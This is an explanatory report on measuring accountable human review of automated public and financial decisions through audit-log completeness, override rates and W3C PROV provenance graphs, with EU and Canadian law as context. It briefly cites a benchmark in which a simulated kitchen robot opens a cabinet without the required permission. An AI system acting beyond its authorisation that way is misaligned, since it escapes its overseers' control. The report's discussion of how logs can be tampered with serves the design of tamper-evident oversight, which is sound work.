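# Audit Trails, Human Override Rates and Provenance Records as Measures of Accountable Review in Public and Financial Decisions

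## How a person reviews an automated recommendation

In human review of automated recommendations, software proposes a decision and a person confirms or changes it before it takes effect. Benefit offices use this process to decide who receives a payment, lenders to decide who gets credit, and electricity system operators to decide which power station to turn up or down. Some of the software is machine learning, but much is older and simpler. It may be a statistical score that adds up weighted facts about a person, a set of fixed rules, or an optimiser, which is a program that searches for the cheapest combination of actions within given limits.

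Institutions tend to name the human reviewer when someone asks who is responsible for the outcome. Whether that answer is adequate depends on how carefully the person reviewed the recommendation, and a person can press "confirm" without looking. Three measures offer some evidence of what the person did: how complete the record of each decision is, how often reviewers depart from what the software proposed, and whether anyone can trace a decision back to the data, rules and model version behind it. All three are indirect, and a single case shows what each can detect.

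### One benefit claim, from form to appeal

*Essential Services*, a European Commission page of worked examples for the EU's AI Act, describes a system that assesses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should receive and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. Suppose such a system receives a claim from a woman who lost her job in March, under a scheme that requires twelve months of contributions.

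Her form lists fourteen months of work. The system also fetches her entry in the contributions database, which shows only eleven months because one employer filed late. It then computes a score of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how likely the claim is to meet the conditions. The office has set the threshold at 0.50, so the system recommends refusing the claim. In this report, a recommendation is the output of a model, rule set or optimiser that a person may accept or change before it takes effect. Nobody has looked at the claim yet, but people made earlier choices that affect it, such as which database to trust and where to set the threshold. The evidence from this stage consists of the stored inputs, the time the system fetched them, the model version and the score.

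The recommendation then goes to the reviewer, the official who confirms or changes it, such as a loan officer in a bank or a control-room engineer on the power grid. The reviewer has little to review if his screen shows only the word "refuse" and a button. If it also shows the mismatch between the form and the database, he can open the payslips the claimant attached and find the missing months. Software can log which documents he opened, how long the file stayed open, whether he wrote to the claimant and what reason he typed. He can produce most of these records without paying attention, for example by opening a payslip and not reading it.

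The official then either refuses the claim, which confirms the recommendation, or grants it, which overrides the recommendation. An override is a final decision that differs in substance from the recommendation, so correcting a misspelt address does not count. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that reviewers were able to change. Recommendations they had no power to change are excluded because they would lower the rate without showing anything about the reviewers' judgment.

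The office then sends the claimant a notice. If the notice discusses her payslips, rather than giving only a stock paragraph about insufficient contributions, that is some evidence that a person considered them. If she appeals, someone outside the original process checks for the first time whether the refusal was right. Appeals are therefore valuable evidence, but they don't cover refusals that nobody contests or payments the office made by mistake, which claimants have no reason to appeal.

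The audit trail records, in time order, who or what did each step that led to the decision. In this case, it would show that the system scored the claim at 09:02 and that the official opened it at 14:10 and confirmed the refusal at 14:11. The provenance record links the decision to the data, rules, model version and people that produced it. It would show that "eleven months" came from the contributions database as it stood on a particular morning, before the late filing arrived. An office can easily have an audit trail without a provenance record. It can then prove that the refusal went through the right steps in the right order, but may be unable to explain where the eleven months came from.

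In another of the European Commission's examples, software scans applications for irregularities or signs of fraud, and a case handler reviews only those it flags. The handler's records therefore don't cover the applications that the software let pass. The Commission classes this system as high-risk despite the human review, because a flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

### Signing off and checking

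A formal sign-off requires only that a person with the right role approve the outcome. In a substantive review, the person forms a view of the case and could have reached a different answer. Both may leave the same entry in the claimant's file, such as "confirmed, 14:11".

The second is possible only under certain working conditions. The reviewer needs real authority to change the outcome. An official who must justify each override in writing, but not each confirmation, has less authority in practice than on paper. The reviewer also needs information beyond the recommendation, and the competence to see that a gap in the contributions record might be a late filing. He needs time as well, and an official with sixty claims to clear in an eight-hour day has only eight minutes for each, even one with fourteen months of payslips. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis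 of oversight and fairness, lists lack of time, lack of knowledge and over-reliance as standard objections to the idea that human overseers correct a system's errors.

Over-reliance can persist even when working conditions are good. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It can develop because a reviewer who has confirmed two hundred sound refusals has learned that checking rarely finds an error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's recommendation even when following it would give better results. An official who remembers one absurd score may overrule the next ten good ones. A reviewer who often overrides the software is therefore not necessarily better than one who seldom does.

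Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, goes further and doubts that review at the end of the chain can provide much accountability. He argues that designers have already fixed the objectives, weights and trade-offs by the time an official sees an output, so formal review can continue even though the designers exercise the real discretion. His main example is a hypothetical city platform that keeps adjusting its own intermediate goals, and a benefit score with a fixed threshold is much simpler. But part of his argument still applies. Checking the payslips carefully does not let the official question the 0.50 threshold, and an error in that threshold would affect thousands of claims.

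People were also tempted to substitute paperwork for scrutiny before any of this software existed. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) traces how American administrative law came to require expert agencies to keep records and state their reasons, because courts could not redo the agencies' technical work. These requirements allowed generalists to review agency action, but in Caputo's account they did so increasingly "by substituting procedural proxies for substantive review".

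### Why the difference matters in EU law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whether a human really takes part in a decision has legal consequences. Article 22(1), in the wording that applied in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

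If the official examined the claim, the refusal was not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If he only clicked, the office needs one of the exceptions. This gives institutions a reason to include a person in the process even if that person does nothing. The EU's data protection authorities, then the Article 29 Working Party, addressed the problem in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that an organisation is still subject to the prohibition if its employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that the oversight must be carried out by someone with the authority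 and competence to change the decision, who must assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. Leaving the payslips unopened fails that test, so it is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the organisation in charge of the data to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. An office that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to provide evidence of that review.

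The leading judgment on Article 22 began with a loan refusal. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a separate company decides on the loan.

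In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that the automated calculation of a credit score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include that calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score had a determining effect on the applicant. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's act counted as a decision, SCHUFA could withhold its explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not supply one because it generally does not have the information.

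The Court considered how closely outcomes followed the score, not how carefully loan officers read their files. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, it relied on the referring court's description of how closely they did. That description comes close to an override rate for applicants with poor scores, whom banks almost always refused, but it does not cover how often banks turned away applicants with good scores. The judges also did not put a percentage on "strongly" or "almost all", so a bank whose officers overrule one low score in five cannot tell from the ruling whether it is covered. It is also uncertain how far the reasoning applies to a benefit office that computes its own scores. Such an office both makes the decision and holds the explanation, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise in the same way.

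The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the consolidated text of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system. The list does not mention algorithm aversion. It covers only what overseers must be able to do, so an office could satisfy it on paper with a reviewer who has never overridden anything. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, tell affected people that it uses such a system, and keep logs. It does not explicitly require that reviewers have enough time, although "support"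 could be read to include it.

The two laws differ in scope. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, including fixed rules, but only to decisions about individual people, so it does not cover an instruction to a power station. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and a simple rule-based calculator may fall outside it. Under the Act, whether the high-risk duties apply can depend on whether a person actually carries out a review. The European Commission treats a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefit decision as exempt, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If case handlers stop doing so, that reason for the exemption no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

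None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Some recent literature still gives the old start date of 2 August 2026, including *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability in applications of large language models.

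None of these provisions sets a numerical test of review, such as a minimum override rate, a minimum time per case or a required share of complete records. The only number in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Chaturvedi and colleagues examined 122 studies and found that the literature has no shared metrics for accountability and often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what power to overrule. Their review covers language models, so it is weaker evidence about credit scores or dispatch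 software, which have a longer history of measurement.

### What each measure can answer

Without a legal threshold, an auditor has to rely on the records left by the decision process. The audit trail records what happened, in this case that the official opened the woman's claim at 14:10 and refused it at 14:11. The override rate measures how often reviewers changed the recommendation across a group of cases, so it can't show how her claim was reviewed. The provenance record shows what information the decision was based on, including the database extract that lacked her employer's filing. With all three, an appeal body could establish that the refusal came from an out-of-date entry and that an official accepted it in a minute. It could not establish whether he looked at the payslips during that minute. If the database had been correct, he could have refused the claim and left identical records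 whether or not he reviewed it carefully.

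## Audit trails and how their completeness is measured

An audit trail is useful as evidence only if it records nearly every decision in enough detail to show how the decision was made. An auditor can measure both coverage and detail, but most figures called "completeness" measure only one.

### What one record needs

The record of a reviewed recommendation may have to answer questions a year later, when the official has changed jobs and the databases have moved on. For the refused unemployment claim, a twelve-field record could look like this:

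| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 48213 |
| Time of recommendation | 14 May, 09:02 |
| Inputs as the system received them | Form: 14 months of work; contributions database: 11 months |
| Model and rule version | Score model 3.2, threshold 0.50 |
| Recommendation | Refuse (score 0.22) |
| What the reviewer's screen showed | "Refuse", the score and the 11 months; payslips behind a link |
| Reviewer | Official 117, authorised to grant or refuse |
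| Time opened | 14 May, 14:10 |
| Final decision | Refuse |
| Time of decision | 14 May, 14:11 |
| Reason | Fewer than 12 months of contributions |
| Later correction or appeal | Appeal received 2 June, outcome pending |

The inputs have to be stored as copies of the values, because a link to the contributions database would return fourteen months once the late filing arrived, and the refusal would then look inexplicable. The screen entry shows what the official could have noticed. Here the screen left out the fourteen months on the claimant's form, so he could have seen the mismatch only by opening the payslips. The last field starts empty for every case, so the software should write "none as of today" in it. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether nobody appealed or an appeal went unrecorded. The version entry links to the provenance record.

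There is no agreed list of fields for an audit record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports one list from the compliance literature: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data accessed and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check and a timestamp. The same literature recommends writing the record when the event happens rather than piecing it together at the end. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) lists six groups of items: the decision's context, its logic, the other systems involved, indicators of its quality, any human override, and times. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, ask for records of human approvals as well as overrides, though they illustrate their framework with an email agent and do not evaluate it.

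If the software creates a human record only when an official overrides its decision, confirmations leave no human record, and an auditor can't tell whether a person saw those cases. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) scanned more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions and found none that combined context, logic, links between systems, quality indicators, override records and times.

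### Coverage needs a second count

Coverage is the share of all decisions that have any record in the audit trail. An auditor cannot calculate it from the trail alone, because decisions the software never logged do not appear there, so the auditor needs a separate count of decisions. In a benefit office, the auditor can count granted claims from the payments in the bank file and refused claims from the refusal notices posted.

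Suppose that in one month the office made 10,000 decisions, starting payment on 6,000 claims and refusing 4,000. The audit trail holds 9,400 records, so coverage appears to be 94%. But when the auditor matches the records to the decisions by claim number, 300 records prove to be duplicates or test entries. Only 9,100 decisions have a record, so coverage is actually 91%.

The other 900 decisions are unlikely to be a random sample. Staff may have handled them by telephone during an outage, or entered payments directly into the finance system because the cases were urgent or unusual. An auditor should therefore check which decisions are missing as well as how many. The second count must also be produced independently of the log. If one program writes both the log and the payment file, a single crash can remove the same cases from both.

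Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes almost exactly this measure for AI agents. Mandato is a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, such as a payment service, and checks every request against a signed authorisation. His "audit completeness" is the share of requests observed by the receiving servers that also appear in the proxy's log. He plans to measure it while deliberately restarting the proxy and cutting off the service that makes its decisions, when the log is most likely to lose entries. The target is 100%, and he would treat any gap as a defect. He has not yet run the test because the system is still being built.

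The reason to expect 100% is that the servers accept connections only from the proxy, so no request can bypass it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly calls records "complete by construction" in a design where one component issues a single record per decision and the others add to it. This claim about the design holds only for decisions that pass through that component, so it would not cover the urgent payment that an official typed in by hand.

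Some measures of completeness use time instead of a second count. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) adds up the gaps during which a robot recorded no decision, divides them by the length of the period and subtracts the result from one. This makes sense for a machine that should decide continuously, since a gap suggests a fault, but it works badly for an office. An office that opens for eight hours a day would score at most 33% over a full day even with a perfect log, and could score just as well if it logged only half its decisions.

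### How small gaps in fields add up

Field completeness is the share of existing records that contain every required item. It can be much lower than the figures for individual fields suggest. If staff and software fill each of the twelve fields 98% of the time, and gaps in one field have nothing to do with gaps in another, the share of records with no gap is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.785

or about 78%. More than one record in five lacks something, although a dashboard that listed the fields separately would show 98% for each.

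If gaps are independent, field completeness is about 78%, which is close to the worst case. If the gaps never fell in the same record, 12 × 2% = 24% of records would have one, and field completeness would be 76%. If they all fell in the same 2% of records, perhaps because one branch office had a faulty form, it would be 98%. To have 95% of records complete with independent gaps, the office would need to fill each field about 99.6% of the time.

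Multiplying coverage by field completeness gives the share of the office's decisions that have a complete record. With coverage of 91% and field completeness of 78%, that share is about 71%. An office that reports only field completeness can raise it by not logging difficult cases, which is one reason to publish both figures.

Neither figure measures whether the entries are informative. Once the reason field becomes mandatory, some officials will type "see file" or a full stop. An auditor can write rules to catch the obvious cases, but no rule will catch a plausible stock phrase.

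A scheme that gives partial credit can also hide which item is missing. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, a set of tests for robot control software, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a kitchen robot that opens a cabinet it needed permission to open. The trace scores 0.6 out of 1 for audit completeness, although it lacks the entry on whether the action was allowed. That entry is the most important one for anyone investigating the incident. An all-or-nothing rule would mark the trace as incomplete.

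Qin and colleagues tested their measure on simulated robots. In 25 scenarios about unauthorised actions, three planners without an audit log unsurprisingly scored 0, and a fourth, which the researchers had given a logger, scored 1.0. They also injected logging gaps into some of the benchmark's hardest scenarios, so the perfect score suggests either that none of those gaps fell in this set or that the measure missed them.

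### The reconstruction test

A more demanding test is to ask an outsider to rebuild decisions from the records. It could work as follows:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of decisions from the independent count, such as the payments and refusal notices. A sample from the audit trail would leave out every decision without a record.
2. Someone who did not work on the cases receives the records and nothing else. He may not telephone the official.
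3. For each case he writes down what the system recommended and on what inputs, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer decided and why.
4. The auditor compares his account with evidence from outside the trail, such as the notice, the payment and the original documents.

The score is the share of sampled decisions that he rebuilds correctly. If he succeeds in 90 cases out of 100, the true share for the whole office is probably between 83% and 94%, so a sample of this size can reveal a serious problem but is too small to distinguish a good office from a slightly better one. In the specimen above, he could explain the refusal but not where the eleven months came from, which the provenance record is meant to show.

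Several proposals from 2026 automate part of this test. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. This is easy to compute, but it checks only that the three entries exist, so a log that reads "Confirmed; grant; insufficient contributions" would pass whether or not a person could follow it.

*Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data* (2026) instead tests whether records form a complete chain. Its software looks for anomalies in companies' environmental reporting, and a flagged anomaly counts as complete if stored records link the source data, the transformation, the detection and the escalation to a person. On the researchers' own system, 94.7% of flagged anomalies had the full chain. The share fell to 61.2% when they removed the component that replays the process, so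 a design choice can greatly affect completeness. Like the fraud check described earlier, this measure excludes items that the software did not flag.

*Brain API* (2026) comes closest to the outsider's task. It describes a control layer that chooses which tool an AI agent may use, and its evaluation tests whether six questions an auditor might ask afterwards can be answered from the record alone. On average, all six could be answered from the system's own decision records, compared with two from the log of an ordinary checker that only admits or rejects a single proposal. Two of the four questions that couldn't be answered from the checker's log were about alternatives, which such a checker never receives, so the gap partly reflects the different jobs the two systems do.

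The same evaluation also recalculated ten decisions from their records, comparing the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy checks with the option actually chosen. All ten matched. An auditor can do this without the original inputs, so a match shows only that a record is consistent with itself, and the refused claim would also pass because eleven is less than twelve.

### Detecting changes to the log

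All of these measures are reliable only if nobody has altered the records since they were made. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a definition of a tamper-evident audit trail as one designed so that later changes, deletions or gaps can be detected. Such a trail does not prevent changes. The usual way to build one uses several layers, each addressing a weakness in the previous one.

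The first layer is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a time in it from 14:11 to 14:31 gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can produce a different text that gives the same code. But someone who alters a record can compute a new hash for it, so a hash stored beside each record offers little protection.

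A hash chain makes each code depend on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash, ‖ joins the two together, and H is the hash function. If an official alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that uses such a chain. The system's checking program goes through the entries in order and stops at the first mismatch.

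An administrator with full access can still alter record 500 and recompute the hashes from there on, or delete the last fifty records, which leaves a shorter chain with no mismatch. A checkpoint addresses both problems by separately recording how many records the chain had at a certain moment and what its last hash was. The system signs the checkpoint with a secret key so that nobody without the key can forge it.

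SuperLocalMemory keeps a note of this kind in a second file on the same machine. This file reveals a deletion only if it is intact, and an administrator who controls the machine could change both this file and the log. A signature doesn't help if the administrator holds the key. The last layer is therefore anchoring, which means sending each checkpoint to someone outside the organisation. Racioppi would use a timestamping service and eventually a provider accredited under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures, whose timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its log on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The outside party needs only the short code and never sees a claimant's data.

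With an outside anchor, auditors can detect any rewriting of records from before the last checkpoint, but the organisation can still suppress a record made since then. Racioppi acknowledges this and suggests more frequent checkpoints or a second party that signs each one. An organisation could also keep two valid logs and show each auditor a different one. Auditors can detect this only by comparing the logs they received. The tampering tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* did not cover this case because they checked one log at a time.

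Even a perfectly protected log does not prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the official types "payslips reviewed" without opening them, the chain preserves the false statement just as it would a true one. The log also can't prove that it covers every event, because omitting an event from the start breaks no link in the chain. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* makes a related point about an older design that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999. That design protects entries made before an attacker takes over the machine, but it can't physically prevent the attacker from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards.

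*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls this further requirement "completeness beyond integrity" and argues that an auditor cannot confirm a claim about an agent without it. The work is theoretical, but it describes a good experiment that nobody has yet run for its method. Researchers would plant known violations in a full set of records, then delete fields or whole records, or cut a log short and sign it again. They would count how often an auditor reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" where the evidence was gone.

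### The AI Act's logging duties

European law requires logs but leaves their contents fairly open. Article 12 of the AI Act applies to the design of high-risk systems. Recital 71, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), states that these systems should technically allow the automatic recording of events over their whole lifetime, but it does not list the fields each entry should contain. The recital also calls for technical documentation of the algorithms, data, testing and risk management. That documentation describes the system in general, so only the log could show, for example, that an official opened a claim at 14:10.

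Article 19 of the text the EU adopted in 2024 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. An appeal can easily last longer than six months, so a benefit office that deletes its logs at the minimum may have none left to show the tribunal.

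Technical standards may eventually settle which fields an audit trail should contain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that, in October 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

Meeting the logging duty does not prove that anyone reviewed the decisions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that logs can support human oversight under Article 14 but do not satisfy it by themselves. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can comply with the letter of the recording duty and still be useless for judging oversight. For example, a log with only the score, the time and the word "confirmed" might be enough for part of Article 12, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the official had the means to notice the missing months.

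### Canada's published questionnaires

Canada asks federal departments about audit trails in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a mandatory questionnaire under the federal directive on automated decision-making. Departments complete it at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Audit trails come under "procedural fairness", together with the system's reasons for its decisions and the ways to challenge them. The guidance also asks departments to have ready any record of the system's recommendations or decisions and any log it generates.

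The scoring gives a department only a weak incentive to keep a good audit trail. The questions on risk-reducing measures are worth up to 77 points. Earning at least 80% of those points lowers a department's risk score by 15%, and earning fewer doesn't lower it at all. A department can therefore lose 15 points and still receive the full reduction, so strong answers on privacy or consultation can make up for a weak audit trail.

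Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) runs the pay system for federal employees and has a large backlog of pay cases. Its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes an AI assistant very similar to the tools in this report. The assistant compares an employee's data with collective agreements and directives, then advises a compensation agent, who makes the decision. It lists the steps behind each recommendation so the agent can check for errors and amend it. The system's risk score fell from 54 to 46, which matches the 15% reduction, so PSPC's answers must have reached the 80% mark in the version of the assessment it used.

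PSPC also reports that agents spent on average 22% less time on cases involving temporary promotions. They may be saving time because they no longer have to search for documents, as the tool intends, or because they check less. Logging how often agents amend the tool's recommendations would help distinguish between these explanations, but someone would still need to test whether the amendments were right.

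A count of how many departments report an adequate audit trail would be useful, but none seems to have been published. It is feasible because the Open Government Portal offers assessments as JSON files, which software can read directly. The count would have to rely on those published files because the online form stores answers on the user's own computer, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains, so the government can't see drafts. Answers from different years may not be directly comparable, because the government team behind the questionnaire has updated its criteria, requirements and scoring since the directive took effect in April 2019, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports.

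Such a count would show what departments claim about their systems. Outside reviewers check some of these claims. Systems at impact levels 2 to 4 need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's guide for reviewers, and GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the documentation supports the answers. Level 1 systems, which are exempt, include a machine-learning tool for managing the Employment Insurance workload, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Even when a reviewer has checked the documents, those documents describe how the logging should work, and only a coverage or reconstruction test can establish whether it works that way.

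### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A more complete audit trail reveals more about the people in it. A full record of the unemployment claim includes the claimant's work history, and an office that keeps it for years creates a second sensitive database. The tamper protection makes this worse because deleting one person's record breaks the chain.

One partial remedy, which Racioppi proposes, is to store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. If a dispute arises, the claimant or the office produces the original payslip and the auditor checks that its hash matches. Random text has to be added to the value before hashing, since otherwise anyone could discover a salary by trying every plausible figure. The method also weakens the reconstruction test, because an outsider with only the records would see a code instead of the number.

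The other remedy is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key, which leaves the chain intact but the contents unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this and warns that an operator must destroy or replace the master key for the period, because anyone who has it can regenerate the keys for individual records. Replacing it lets the operator keep some records readable where needed. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still identify a person.

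Staff have a different objection. A trail that records when an official opened each file, and for how long, also lets managers see who is slow. Officials ranked by speed have a reason to confirm recommendations without checking them, and those ranked by the number of documents opened have a reason to open documents they don't read. Either ranking makes the trail weaker evidence of careful review. A sensible rule would give managers team totals and reserve named records for appeals, audits and investigations. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites American federal security controls that support part of this arrangement by requiring organisations to divide sensitive duties between people and protect audit information from unauthorised changes.

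Keeping a complete audit trail puts a burden on both computers and people. A system can delay each decision until it has safely stored the record, which protects coverage but slows the work, or it can continue and risk a gap. Mandato is designed to stop if its checks fail, while SuperLocalMemory notes the failure and continues if it can't write its checkpoint. Racioppi wants the delay Mandato adds to be at most 5% of a typical tool's running time for 95% of automatically approved requests, but he has not yet measured it.

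A benefit office is likely to spend more on the time officials take to type reasons than on storage. If an official spends thirty seconds on a written reason for each of sixty claims, that takes half an hour of an eight-hour day, or about 6% of his time. Asking for a reason only when he overrides would take less time, but it would also make confirming the easier choice. The office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, chosen before he decides, so that the request does not depend on his decision.

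## Provenance records that trace a decision to its sources

A provenance record stores what each result depended on, so it can show why the software counted eleven months of contributions for the refused unemployment claim when the form listed fourteen. The audit trail does not show this, because a log stores the order in which things happened.

The order of events in a log is a poor guide to which of them a decision depended on. Suppose the office's server fetched the contributions data at 08:58, updated a table of postcodes at 09:00 and scored the claim at 09:02. A reader can't tell from the log whether the postcodes affected the score. The threshold of 0.50 certainly affected the recommendation, but managers may have set it two years earlier, in which case nobody reading that morning's entries would find it.

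### One refusal as a graph

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted PROV, a general model for provenance records. Moreau and Missier (2013) define its three basic types in *PROV-DM*. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a score or a set of rules. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

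Named relations connect these items into a graph. When people draw one, the arrows point from the future to the past, as Gil and Miles (2013) explain in *PROV Model Primer*, so a decision points back to whatever produced it. In words, the graph for the refused claim could look like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of claim 48213 | was generated by | Review, 14 May, 14:10 to 14:11 |
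| Review | was associated with | Official 117 |
| Official 117 | acted on behalf of | Benefit office |
| Review | used | Recommendation to refuse |
| Recommendation | was generated by | Scoring run, 14 May, 09:02 |
| Scoring run | used | Claim form (14 months) |
| Scoring run | used | Contributions extract of 14 May (11 months) |
| Scoring run | used | Score model 3.2 |
| Scoring run | used | Rule set 7 (12 months required, threshold 0.50) |
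| Recommendation | was derived from | Contributions extract of 14 May |
| Contributions extract | was derived from | Employers' filings received by 14 May |
| Rule set 7 | was attributed to | Head of benefits policy |

The extract is dated because, in PROV, each revision of a thing is a new entity. The claimant's contributions entry on 14 May is a different entity from her entry in June, after the late filing arrived.

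The provenance record has no arrow from the review to the payslips. If the software reliably adds an arrow whenever an official opens a document, the missing arrow is evidence that the official never opened the payslips. It is not evidence of this if the software doesn't track documents, so an auditor has to know what the software could record.

An arrow showing that one thing derives from another would not prove much either. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation requires that the earlier thing influenced the later one, and PROV leaves it to whoever writes the record to determine whether it did. A benefit office must therefore decide whether to record a refusal as derived from the recommendation the official saw, which is difficult. The refusal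 derives from the recommendation if he simply accepted it, but arguably not if he ignored it and reached the same answer from the documents. Software can observe that the recommendation was on his screen, but not whether he accepted or ignored it.

### Tracing a decision backwards

A backward query starts at a decision and follows the arrows until none are left. To find which data, rule version and model version produced this refusal, the query goes from the refusal to the review, then to the recommendation and the scoring run, where it branches to the form, the extract, model 3.2 and rule set 7. The branch through the extract ends at the employers' filings received by 14 May. An investigator can then compare those filings with the fourteen months on the form and see which employer is missing.

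She has to make that comparison herself because the graph contains only what the system used, and the late filing was not available to it. Because the versions are stored, she can also rerun model 3.2 with fourteen months instead of eleven, leaving everything else unchanged. If the score rises above 0.50, the missing months determined the recommendation. If it stays at 0.22, something else in the model kept it low, and correcting the database would not have changed the recommendation.

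Gil and Miles give the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance shows that a chart company combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart, and it names the employee responsible for both steps. The blogger can therefore look for the error in the original data, the grouping by region or the drawing. The newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supplied part of the record, so the search would have stopped early if any of them had kept no record.

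### Finding every decision that used a faulty file

The forward query follows the same arrows in the opposite direction. Suppose the office bases benefit amounts on past earnings, and on 2 May it loads an income file from a payroll company. On 20 June the company admits that the file left out overtime. The office now needs to know which decisions used the file.

With only a log, staff could list every decision since 2 May, or about 16,000 at 10,000 a month. Provenance records let them start at the file and trace the income figures copied from it, the recommendations that used those figures, and the resulting decisions. If this gives 240 decisions, staff would need to recalculate only those, and perhaps only 70 of the amounts would change, since many claimants never worked overtime.

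The search can also return too many decisions. If the office uses the same file to update an average wage that appears in every calculation, every later decision depends slightly on that file. Staff need a rule for excluding such remote effects, and they should record it because it determines which cases they reopen.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, argue for using provenance to hold organisations to account, by tracing a decision back through the chain of its inputs and forward to its "flow-on effects". Researchers had mostly used provenance to make scientific results reproducible. "Decision provenance" also covers choices people made when they designed the system. In the authors' example, a faulty sensor's reading passes from one system to another and causes disruption far away, where nobody would think of checking the sensor. *Towards an accountable Internet of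 Things* (2021), which restates the idea, includes system settings, business processes and the state of the workflow among the things worth recording.

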